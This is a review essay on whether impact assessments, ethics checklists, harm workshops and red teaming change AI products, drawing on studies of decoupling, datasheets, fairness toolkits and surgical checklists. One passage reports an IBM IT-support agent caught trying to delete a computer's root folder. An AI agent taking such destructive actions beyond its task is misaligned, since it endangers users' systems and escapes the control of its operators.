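# Do anticipatory design exercises change what AI developers build?

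## What the exercises are and what would show that they changed a product

Anticipatory exercises are structured activities that a developer carries out before releasing a product, to foresee harm while the product can still be changed. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use impact assessments, ethics checklists, harm anticipation workshops and red teaming. These exercises are part of what the industry calls responsible AI, the work of finding and reducing the harms of AI systems. Most technology companies took up this work in earnest in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). Many now employ a responsible AI team, but that team usually does not own the products it examines, and the product team, the managers and engineers who build a product, normally decides what ships.

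Each of these exercises produces a document, such as a completed form, a list of possible victims or a test report. A design change is a difference in what the company builds or releases, such as different training data, a different model, a removed feature, narrower permitted uses, or a postponed or cancelled launch. The documents are easy to find and count, but it is much harder to establish whether a design change followed and whether the exercise caused it.

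### The four kinds of exercise

An impact assessment is a written set of questions about a system's purpose, the people it affects and the harm it might do. Either the developers or the organisation buying the system answers the questions, and other people often review the answers. Deng and colleagues cite a template that Bogucka and colleagues drew up in 2024 with AI developers and compliance specialists. It won praise for matching the requirements of the European Union's AI Act while fitting the way developers work. The idea comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, required federal agencies to write down the likely effects of major projects before going ahead.

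An ethics checklist is a fixed list of items that a team confirms or discusses at set points in development. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, for example, contains questions for organisations that want their systems to treat people fairly, and covers every stage from the first business case to monitoring after launch. Checklists became standard in aviation after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935, and surgeons later adopted them.

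In a harm anticipation workshop, a team imagines who could be hurt by a product and how, sometimes with the help of cards, games or software. Farsight is one such program, which developers use while still trying out an idea. According to *RiskLens* (2026), Farsight searches a collection of incident reports for those that most resemble the developer's prompt. It also generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can explore and edit. The workshops grew largely out of design research. Judgment Call, a game that Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy published in 2019, combines value sensitive design, which treats human values as design requirements, with design fiction, which uses invented stories to think about technology.

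Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults. Microsoft's open-source program PyRIT automates part of this work by sending a model hostile prompts and scoring the replies. Deng and colleagues report that some companies also invite ordinary users to take part, because users come upon unusual cases that staff overlook. The name goes back to Cold War military games, in which a red team played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists later borrowed the name and the practice.

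The exercises differ in how early they can start. A team can hold a workshop or fill in an assessment when the product is only a plan and still easy to drop. Red teaming needs a system that runs. By then the easiest mitigation (any measure that reduces a foreseen harm) may be a filter on the system's output, even where a redesign would work better.

### From a foreseen harm to a changed product

A foreseen harm leads to a lasting design change only if five things happen.

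1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone records it where others will see it.
3. Someone proposes a mitigation.
4. Someone with authority over the product adopts the mitigation.
5. The mitigation stays in place.

A case from IBM shows the first of these. An AI agent is a program that acts with some independence and has access to other software. IBM's security staff flagged one, built for IT support, for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. The agent's developer described the incident in an interview for *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 people building such agents at IBM. From there, somebody might enter the fault in a register, and an engineer might suggest taking away the agent's permission to delete files. A manager would then have to accept an agent that can do fewer jobs.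 Months later a customer might ask for automatic clean-up, and the restriction would either survive the next version or disappear.

The 35 interviews show that noticing a risk does not ensure that developers control it. Developers readily named risks that affected how well their agents worked; 19 of them talked about inaccurate models. They were less aware of effects further from the product, such as lost jobs. They also hesitated over mitigations that lowered the product's value, conflicted with the schedule or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. When they did add controls, they lacked reliable ways to tell whether those controls worked. If a study had measured only these teams' awareness of technical risks, its results would have looked like a success.

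Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, draws a similar distinction at the level of the individual engineer. She studies ethical sensitivity, the propensity to notice the socially important aspects of one's work, analyse them and act on them. An engineer can notice and analyse an issue without acting on it. In a company, this process can stop at more points, because the person who notices an issue is often not the person who decides what to do about it.

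Much of the favourable evidence on anticipatory exercises concerns the early steps of noticing and recording. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues summarise, practitioners credited Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a set of design guidelines, with helping them notice risks to customers that they had previously overlooked. Deng and colleagues also report that some companies now count high-quality documentation towards employees' performance targets. This gives employees a reason to record their work, but they can meet the target whether or not anyone changes the product.

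If seven in ten harms pass each of the five steps, and the steps are independent, about 17 in 100 (0.7⁵) get through all five. In practice the steps are probably not independent. A product team with time for two fixes before launch will make two, whether it leaves a workshop with five problems or fifty. The longer list may still help if it lets the team choose the two worst. But noticing ten times as many problems would not lead to ten times as many changes, and it might not lead to any more changes at all.

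Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, recommend that anyone testing such a tool first write out a theory of change, a sequence of causal statements linking use of the tool to its intended result. Their example is a form for describing datasets. If the people who create a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and if practitioners read the form before choosing the dataset, then practitioners will train systems only on suitable data. An evaluator can test each "if" separately, and might find that the form was filled in well but practitioners never read it.

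### Decoupling

A company can run every exercise on schedule and still build what it would have built without them. Sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation's formal policies and procedures do not affect its actual work. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which asked why so many organisations keep up elaborate structures that do little for efficiency.

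Meyer and Rowan argue that modern societies have firm notions of what a proper school, hospital or business looks like, including its departments, credentials and procedures. An organisation that adopts these gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, even if they don't improve its output. Eventually, though, the procedures interfere with daily work, and close inspection would reveal the mismatch. So the organisation keeps the procedures but lets the work depart from them, and it relies on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. Hospitals, in their account, treat patients but avoid looking closely at cure rates.

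Decoupling does not require cynicism. The staff who fill in the forms may believe in them, and the theory depends on people assuming that their colleagues act in good faith. Decoupling is also more likely where results are hard to measure. Preventing harm is a clear case, since a company can count completed assessments but can hardly count the people its product did not hurt. If the theory is right, assessments should multiply while evidence of their effects stays thin. Thin evidence does not prove decoupling, however, because evidence would also be thin if the exercises worked and outsiders had no way to check.

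The sociologists Bromley and Powell later distinguished two forms of decoupling. In the simpler form, a company announces a policy and then ignores it. In the other, means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy faithfully, but it does little to achieve its purpose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) presents AI ethics as a good candidate for the second form. Public pressure for transparency makes an ignored policy look like a moral failure, so companies have reason to be seen following their procedures. An auditor who checks only that every launch had its review would detect the first form but not the second.

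Decoupling does not always start at the top, either. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, traces some of it to individuals who have to make decisions with unclear roles, great uncertainty and incentives that favor other goals. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that the reverse can also happen, because employees who interpret a company's policy can put into practice values that had been only symbolic. A procedure that is symbolic at first may therefore begin to influence decisions after a few years, and a study at one moment would not show whether its influence was growing or shrinking.

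Deng and colleagues think responsible AI may already be repeating a pattern from employment law. After the United States passed laws against discrimination at work, companies built up personnel departments and complaint procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of diligence even where practices had not changed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented this, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues seem right to call this only a possibility for responsible AI, since showing that a particular company's reviews change nothing requires knowing what happened to its products.

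### What researchers have measured

Berman and colleagues examined how researchers had evaluated responsible AI tools, a category that includes checklists and workshop guides. In late 2022 they found 243 tools, 145 of which fitted their definition. They picked 27 of these for variety and analysed the 37 publications that discussed evaluations of them. The 27 tools are not a representative sample, and they include more than anticipatory exercises. Ten were software toolkits and six were documentation formats, while five were workshop guides.

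Most of the evaluations dealt with usability, meaning how easily the intended users can work with a tool. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether and how far using the tool causes the intended result in a given setting. One tried out a workshop guide in a classroom, and another did so in a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that its guide had a "societal impact" because it helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth said that measures taken from users capture only part of what makes a project succeed. As described, none of the four compared finished products.

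The usual methods explain why. Nine publications reported workshops, seven reported surveys that followed some other activity, and seven offered worked examples. Researchers observed whether people used a tool as intended and read its output correctly, or asked them what they thought of it. Participants often worked alone on a public dataset unrelated to their jobs. In one evaluation, the researchers told participants to act as the decision-maker for their team. That is a reasonable way to study how a person interprets an analysis, but it leaves the fourth step untested because it gives every participant authority that a real engineer may lack.

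A larger and more recent count had a similar result. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, found evidence of any validation for 82 of 226 tools, or 36.3%. Even a test of the code or a hypothetical case study counted as validation. Microsoft's fairness checklist is among the 82. Of those 82 tools, about 78% addressed developers and 18.3% addressed an organisation's leaders, who have the most power to stop or redirect a product. Only 17.1% covered the earliest stage, when an organisation decides whether the system is worth building.

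Deng and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research published between 2018 and August 2025 and found 161 papers that studied practitioners in industry. The table shows the main methods.

| Method | Papers | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 participants on average |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 on average, with wide variation |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 participants on average |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people at work) | 3 | not given |
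| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some papers combined methods; 18 of the papers with workshops also used interviews. The shortage of experiments is still striking, because an experiment is the most direct way to find out whether an exercise causes anything. Even the existing experiments do not necessarily measure effects on a product. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave software engineers and students eleven ethical decisions to make about imaginary cases. They found that showing participants a code of ethics had virtually no effect on their answers.

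In an interview, a manager can explain why a team dropped a feature, and a few dozen such accounts will show where concerns tend to get stuck. For instance, the complaint that companies give responsible AI work a low priority appears in more than 120 of the 161 papers, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one firm. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how often an exercise changes a product, and they cannot show how the same product would have turned out without the exercise.

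The papers also leave out large parts of the industry. Most concern older systems that predict or classify, and few concern generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study the frontier laboratories in particular, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Work published since their cut-off has begun to cover generative AI, using familiar methods. The IBM study of agents used interviews, and *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) includes a survey of 30 designers who rated a new toolkit.

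### Why it is hard to credit a change to an exercise

To learn what a review changed, a researcher needs to know what happens to similar products without one, and companies rarely provide that comparison. If a company reviews its riskiest products most closely, those products may well cause more trouble after launch than the ones it barely reviewed, even when the reviews do some good. Comparing a company with its own past is also misleading, because other things change over the same period. Deng and colleagues cite a researcher who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and heard that people now treated AI ethics as more important. Public debate and the prospect of regulation had also grown over those years, so the change can't be attributed to any single exercise.

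Other fields have methods for dealing with this problem. Education researchers randomly assign schools or classes to a new curriculum and compare their results with those of a control group. When they cannot randomise, they look for situations that approximate random assignment. An AI company would create one if it required a full review only above a certain risk score, since products just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, or if it introduced reviews one division at a time. Berman and colleagues recommend borrowing such methods, but they add that the field has not settled on an outcome measure or on what counts as a proper control group. AI development also changes quickly, and a tool may change halfway through its trial. A laboratory experiment avoids that problem but provides little evidence about what happens in a real company.

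Recruitment is another source of error. Researchers often recruit through their own networks and practitioner forums, and Berman and colleagues warn that this can produce participants who care far more about responsible AI than the eventual users do. The tool then looks more effective than it is. In the recent survey of 30 designers, participants gave the toolkit uniformly high ratings, which the researchers linked to their sample of experienced designers already engaged with AI. In the IBM study, all 35 developers had already worked on the risks of their agents in some way. An exercise may do very little for such people because they would have raised the problem anyway, or a great deal because they are willing to use it. Neither result applies to a team that is required to attend.

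Berman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have evaluations that never reach the public. A company has reason to publicise a launch it improved and to keep quiet about a warning it overruled. It may also keep quiet about a successful change, since announcing one means admitting that an earlier design was dangerous. The published cases are therefore probably not typical, though the direction of the bias is unclear. The researchers with the best access are often insiders. Five of the nine people who wrote the 161-paper review work at Microsoft Research, and the three people who coded the IBM interviews were IBM employees at the time, although the researchers checked the coding by discussing it with colleagues outside the company.

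Finally, researchers cannot observe a harm that was prevented. If a company restricts a chatbot and no scandal follows, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. This is a good reason to ask about design changes first, because a researcher can at least observe a removed feature or a postponed launch. But a design change does not by itself show that the product became less harmful, since some mitigations fail or cause problems of their own.

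A single case can be fairly convincing even without a comparison group. The best evidence would be a dated plan from before the exercise, a record of the harm the exercise identified, a decision by someone with authority that refers to this finding, and a released product that differs from the plan accordingly. The evidence should also rule out other common causes, such as a complaint from a large customer, a lawyer's warning or a scandal at a competitor. Few published accounts are likely to include all of this, and a case with only some of it deserves less weight.

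### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company puts 100 launches through a review. The reviewers flag 40 of them for a possible harm, and the product teams then change 15 of the 40. Nine of those 15 would have changed anyway, because an engineer had already planned the fix or a customer had complained, so the review changed six products. If later versions undo two of those six changes, four remain.

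The company could truthfully announce that its review found concerns in 40% of launches, or that 15 launches changed after review. The second figure could be mistaken for the review's effect, which it overstates by a factor of two and a half. Even a careful employee could not easily correct the mistake, because the company's records would not show which nine changes would have happened anyway. Estimating that number would require another 100 similar launches that went without review. If nine of those changed, the difference would again be six.

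Even that would not be conclusive, because a gap of six could easily be luck with groups of this size. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference between 15 in 100 and 9 in 100 runs from about minus 3 to plus 15 percentage points, so the review might have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the company would need roughly 460 launches in each group, and few developers release that many comparable products.

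The count can also be too low, because teams that know a review is coming may drop a risky feature beforehand. If the teams behind five of the 60 unflagged launches did so, the review changed 11 products, but the record of flags omits five of them. Those five would show up only in a comparison with teams that knew from the start that nobody would review their work.

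## Checklists, ethics codes and documentation templates

Written aids are the cheapest anticipatory exercises. A company can give every engineer a code of ethics, which sets out the general duties of a profession, or an ethics checklist for a particular product. Another option is a documentation template, a set of questions that the makers of a dataset or model answer for its future users. Written aids are also fairly easy to test, because a researcher can give one to a random group of engineers and withhold it from the rest. Several of the field's few controlled experiments do this.

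### How a checklist could help

A checklist might work by reminding people of things they would otherwise forget, by making a team pause, or by giving a worried employee an accepted reason to speak. Madaio, Stark and colleagues explored all three while designing Microsoft's fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They held 14 interviews, then 27 workshops in which participants marked the draft items their teams would find easy or hard to carry out. The study is a good record of what practitioners thought would help, but it did not test whether the checklist changed any product.

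Reminders work best when experts already know the right steps. In a cockpit, the co-pilot can read out an item and the pilot can confirm it. But after a series of airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots were skipping items, or running several together, when they thought other checks covered them. Preventing harm from AI seldom comes down to following known steps. The first item on the fairness checklist is to "scrutinize" the team's vision of the system for possible harms to different groups, and to weigh these against the benefits. A reminder is not enough for this, because the team still has to work out the answer. Madaio and colleagues therefore preferred a model from structural engineering, where a checklist is a way to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. There is little research on whether those checklists work, and most of it relies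 on simulations.

Most participants could name points at which their teams already paused, so the designers arranged the checklist items by stage of development. But teams were under strong pressure to keep moving. "I get paid to go fast," one participant said, adding that competitors worked to a weekly schedule. A participant with experience of accessibility checks, which test whether disabled people can use a product, said that teams at first shipped products despite accessibility problems but later delayed launches until they had fixed them. By then the checks had become something like a release gate, which a product cannot pass until a named person or body has approved it.

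Raising ethical concerns can hurt a person's reputation or career, and a checklist could make it easier. One participant explained that development had no checkpoint at which anyone was supposed to object, so the only way to do it was by being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another had watched senior employees tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is hard advice to follow. If a checklist requires someone to raise possible harms, the person who does so is only doing their job. Madaio and colleagues cite some support from medicine, where research found that nurses felt more able to voice safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. However, a product manager can hear a concern and still ship the product. Participants thought the checklist would need visible support from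 senior leaders, and might also need to count in managers' performance evaluations.

Several participants also feared that teams would fill in the checklist without thinking. One warned that any item demanding a certain number of things would be "easy to game". For this reason, the designers avoided numerical thresholds and wrote items that call for discussion. But a manager looking at a completed item cannot easily tell whether the team discussed it for an hour or filled it in within two minutes. Checklists also usually lack the outside reader that companies assign to longer impact assessments.

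A single checklist also won't suit every team. Participants expected product managers to adapt it, as they had already done with privacy and accessibility checklists. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) later studied how teams adapt such resources, on the grounds that general-purpose ones often lack the detail a team needs. Adapting a list takes time and lets a team drop the items it finds most awkward.

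### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and faced 11 dilemmas, many adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each dilemma, such as whether to take data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

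The researchers told 78 randomly chosen participants that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. The two groups did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students in the code group who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change this result.

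This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points or more on a given dilemma. On a question about collecting user data, for example, 28% of the students with the code chose the first option, against 44% of those without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Some dilemmas also left almost no room for the code to change answers. In the one about taking data home, more than nine in ten students in both groups chose to stay late. The control group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a single sentence about ethics, which seems to be very little. Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions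 where a code was present and two that found no effect.

They did find one difference when they examined whether knowing about a real scandal affects what people say they would do. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software lowered a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). But the researchers had not assigned students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so the result does not establish that a vivid case teaches more than a list of principles.

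A code addressed to developers also has limited reach, however well they absorb it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that many ethical questions, including whether to build a tool at all, are for the business rather than the individual engineer to decide.

### Datasheets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a more specific document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet is a list of questions and answers about where a dataset came from, what it contains and which uses would be unsuitable. The proposal's aims included reducing unwanted bias in machine learning systems and helping people choose suitable data.

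In July 2020, Boyd ran an experiment to test whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems, which she reported in her doctoral thesis that year. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and then to recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". The engineers also received 171 training photographs, of which Boyd classified 71% as showing men and 89% as showing white people. She randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do, and then answered increasingly direct questions.

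Of the 11 engineers with a datasheet, seven raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven first did so while reading the datasheet. The result is encouraging but weak, because groups this small would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five even if datasheets made no difference (p = 0.22 by Fisher's exact test). The timing may also have mattered, since Boyd ran the sessions during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on many people's minds.

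Boyd then asked the engineers directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end of the interview, all but one of the 23 had named at least one problem, eleven of them only when asked. The exception was the only engineer who received a datasheet and did not read it. The eleven evidently knew enough to see a problem, but perhaps did not think of it as part of the task. A plain question might therefore achieve much of what a long document does. Boyd suggests asking it at irregular intervals, because people who hear it at every meeting may get into the habit of saying no.

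Datasheets had an advantage in the experiment that they may not have in practice. Boyd filled in the form herself and stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. In a company, the people who collected the data might not know this, or might not write it down. Some practitioners who worked on the Microsoft checklist said data was especially hard to document when it arrived in a continuous stream or came from another company. The form must also be filled in before the engineers train the model, or it can't influence their choice of data.

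The engineers who noticed the imbalance disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the training data to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from every group, and one wanted to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening the photographs of light-skinned people, but one of them dropped the idea after realizing that facial features differ too. Four engineers considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Perhaps the details about the data's origin gave them the confidence to reject it. One engineer without a datasheet went further and considered stopping the project. These were only plans, since the experiment did not require anyone to build anything.

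### Reminders, technical guidance and better data

The most informative experiment examined what engineers built. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. Most were taking a machine learning course at a large research university, though over half of them had already graduated and 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had almost four years of experience on average. The students did the task as graded homework, while the freelancers competed for prizes based on accuracy.

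Each algorithm predicted the test scores of 20,000 people whose data the engineers had not seen, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken the test as part of an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check each prediction against a true score. The researchers also included pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether an algorithm treated them differently.

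The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Three received skewed training data, a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. The fourth received representative data.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None (control group) | Biased predictions |
| Representative | None | The largest reduction in bias |
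| Skewed | A short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly through lower variance |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

Interpreting the reminder's effect requires distinguishing bias from variance. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and three engineers' algorithms predict 230, 250 and 270. The predictions are 10 points too low on average, which is the bias, and their spread is the variance. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, the predictions might become 240, 250 and 260. The average squared error falls from about 367 to 167, but the average prediction is still 250, so the algorithms underrate her by as much as before on average. The experiment found a similar pattern, in which a reminder about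 bias improved the engineers' work in general but did little to reduce the bias.

The technical paper addressed the problem more directly because it explained what to do. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. In *Biased Programmers?*, their preregistration of the study, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had suspected that programmers might misunderstand new techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly. The success of those who understood the paper may not be due to the paper itself. Random assignment made the four groups comparable, but it didn't determine who understood the paper, and those who did may already have been better engineers.

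Representative data helped most. About a third of its benefit arose because engineers with better data worked longer on their algorithms and responded more strongly to rewards, apparently because an extra hour of work achieved more. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men.

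This result counts against exercises that only raise awareness. The engineers who received the reminder got much of what a short ethics training session provides, a timely warning about a specific risk. Their grades or prizes also depended on how well their algorithms worked for a representative population, an incentive that many product teams lack. If a team tests its model on data as skewed as its training data, a biased model can look accurate, and nobody has a reason to correct it. An exercise is more likely to reduce bias if it leads someone to obtain better data. The researchers supplied that data in the experiment, but a company would have to pay for it and perhaps delay the launch. The four engineers in Boyd's study who thought of replacing the photographs had the most promising remedy, but on a real project they would have needed a manager to agree.

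It is less clear how far these results apply to current products. The experiment ended in 2019, and Cowgill's CV (2026) still lists it as a 2020 conference paper. The engineers in the experiment trained small models from scratch. Many product teams now build on a large model that someone else trained, so they can't replace its training data. The experiment did not cover the choices left to them, such as written instructions, filters and limits on use.

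### Toolkits and box-ticking

If engineers often fail to apply technical advice, software that applies it for them might work better. Fairness toolkits are collections of code for measuring and reducing differences in a model's results between groups of people. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) studies how two of them, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, affect the way practitioners handle harm.

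The researchers recruited 30 practitioners between April and June 2022 and gave them a model to develop. Those who already knew one of the toolkits completed a single task in an interview of about an hour. The others completed one task, received a tutorial on a toolkit and then completed a second, so the researchers could compare their approach before and after the tutorial. The researchers could also compare newcomers with experienced users, although they had not assigned participants to these groups. The participants were unpaid volunteers, many of whom hoped to learn about algorithmic harm, and the analysis relies on what they reported doing.

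The toolkits made participants more aware of mathematical measures of fairness and more likely to use them. They did not lead participants to consider wider harms, such as a system's harmful purpose or poor working conditions for the people who label its data. Among some participants, they encouraged what the researchers call a checkbox culture, in which running the measurements replaces thinking about their limits. For example, a team building software to predict which employees will join a union could use a toolkit to make the predictions equally accurate for men and women, then report that the system was fair.

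Balayn and colleagues found that practitioners used the same toolkit quite differently, depending on their training, their personal background and, especially, their organisation's incentives. Some engineers investigated further after seeing the measurements, while others stopped there. A company that buys a toolkit and changes nothing else should therefore expect uneven results.

### What happened when hospitals adopted checklists

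Nobody has tracked an AI checklist from its adoption to a count of harms. Surgeons have done this with their checklists, but hospitals know within weeks whether a patient has died or had a complication, and AI developers don't get such quick feedback on harms.

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on a 19-item checklist that surgical teams had tried in eight hospitals in eight countries. According to the *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% before the checklist to 7.0% after it (p < 0.001), and deaths also fell significantly. If the checklist caused the whole change, it prevented major complications in 4 of every 100 patients. The World Health Organization promoted the checklist, and the United Kingdom and Canada made checklists compulsory.

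Urbach and colleagues then studied hospitals in Ontario, Canada, that had to adopt a surgical checklist. Their 2014 study was much larger, with 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after it, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. They found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. Chance could not plausibly have hidden an effect as large as the one in 2009, because in groups of this size it would rarely move even a 10% complication rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

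One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without changing how their surgical teams behaved. A mandate can ensure that someone ticks every box, but not that the surgeon stops and listens. Other research makes this plausible. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* used direct observation and found that teams did not follow the checklist fully and that compliance differed between specialties. In Toronto, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, treated the compliance process itself as a danger. The hospitals in the 2009 study, by contrast, had joined a research project and knew that someone was measuring their results.

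The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after, and care may have improved for other reasons, such as the attention that comes with being studied. The Ontario study also made a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have hidden a small benefit there. Finally, the checklist may work mainly where care has more room to improve, as it did in the 2009 study's eight hospitals, a diverse group with a starting complication rate of 11%.

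Smaller studies do not settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations in which complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also includes an American study of 6,935 patients at a hospital that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell there from 24.1% to 11.5%. Bowel surgery had by far the most infections to begin with, which fits the idea that poor starting conditions leave more room for improvement. The other six specialties studied showed no significant change. The overall infection rate barely moved, from 3.13% to 2.96%, and deaths did not fall. The extra training was evidently not enough to reproduce the 2009 results.

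An AI company's rule that every team must complete a fairness checklist before launch resembles Ontario's mandate more than the voluntary adoption at the eight hospitals. The company is also at a disadvantage because a fairness checklist depends on open discussion, whereas anyone in an operating room can see whether the team has done many of the items on a surgical checklist. Ontario's hospitals also had records that could show the mandate was not working. Few AI developers keep comparable records, so a checklist that achieved nothing could remain compulsory for years.

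## Workshops and tools for imagining harms

Checklists and templates mostly direct attention to harms that the people who wrote them already knew about. In a harm anticipation workshop, the people building a product think of harms themselves, which should help when the product is new and nobody has written a checklist for it. There is decent evidence that these workshops, and software that imitates them, help people name more harms, but much less evidence that people then build something different.

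### A session from start to finish

Most sessions follow roughly the same order. The team says what the product is for and how people might use it, including in unintended ways. The team then lists the people each use would affect, imagines how they could be hurt, ranks the harms and decides what to do. The four steps in Microsoft's harm modelling, a written guide for developers, are defining the product's purpose, describing its uses, considering the people involved and assessing the potential for harm. Developers are meant to consider what each group values, how it should benefit and how the technology could harm it.

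*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents software of the same name for anticipating harms. In the paper's invented example, Rosa, the only English teacher at an under-resourced school in Vietnam, wants to build an app that comments on students' essays. The software suggests ways the app might be used, people it might affect and harms it might cause, and Rosa can edit these suggestions.

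| Step | What Rosa does |
|---|---|
| Uses | Picks out a use that matches her own plan: teachers giving feedback on student writing |
| People affected | Considers students, teachers and the school |
| Harms | Notes that students may not get feedback suited to them, that checking the app's comments may take longer than grading, and that the school might be legally liable |
| Ranking | Rates the loss of personal feedback as very severe, and deletes a suggestion that teachers could lose their jobs |
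| Action | Stops work on the app and takes the list to her colleagues |

Rosa has much more freedom than most developers. She works on the app alone and no customer is waiting for it, so she can drop it without anyone's permission. She could also have changed the design, perhaps by limiting the app to spelling and grammar. In a company, somebody would have to persuade the product's owner to accept either outcome.

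Games serve a similar purpose more playfully. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers of Judgment Call based it on Microsoft's ethical principles and wanted it to allow uncomfortable conversations. In another game, What Could Go Wrong?, players draw a card that names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and combine it with cards that name a user or an event, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts. They then discuss what could go wrong.

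### The Farsight experiment

Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes prompts, the instructions given to a language model. Its designers wanted to reach people who would not otherwise think about harm. In an early design session with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts. One engineer said they used compliance tools only when forced to.

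Wang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 42 other Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes examining a program that detects toxic text, using one of three randomly assigned aids. Fourteen participants used Farsight, 14 used a lighter version with less to edit, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm modelling with a published list of harm types. Finally, to show what they had learned, everyone worked unaided again on an article summariser much like the email summariser.

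Participants who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer, or about two fewer in total across 14 people. The researchers suspect that the long guide tired some of them out, so its poor result may be weak evidence of what it taught them.

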